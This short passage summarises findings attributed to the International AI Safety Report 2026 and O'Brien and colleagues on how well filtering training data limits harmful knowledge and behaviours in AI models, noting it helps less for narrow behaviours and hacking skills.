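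The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive, or to comply with harmful requests, without any specialised knowledge. Filtering would probably also offer little protection against hacking, because much of the necessary skill is ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn and which RL is good at improving.
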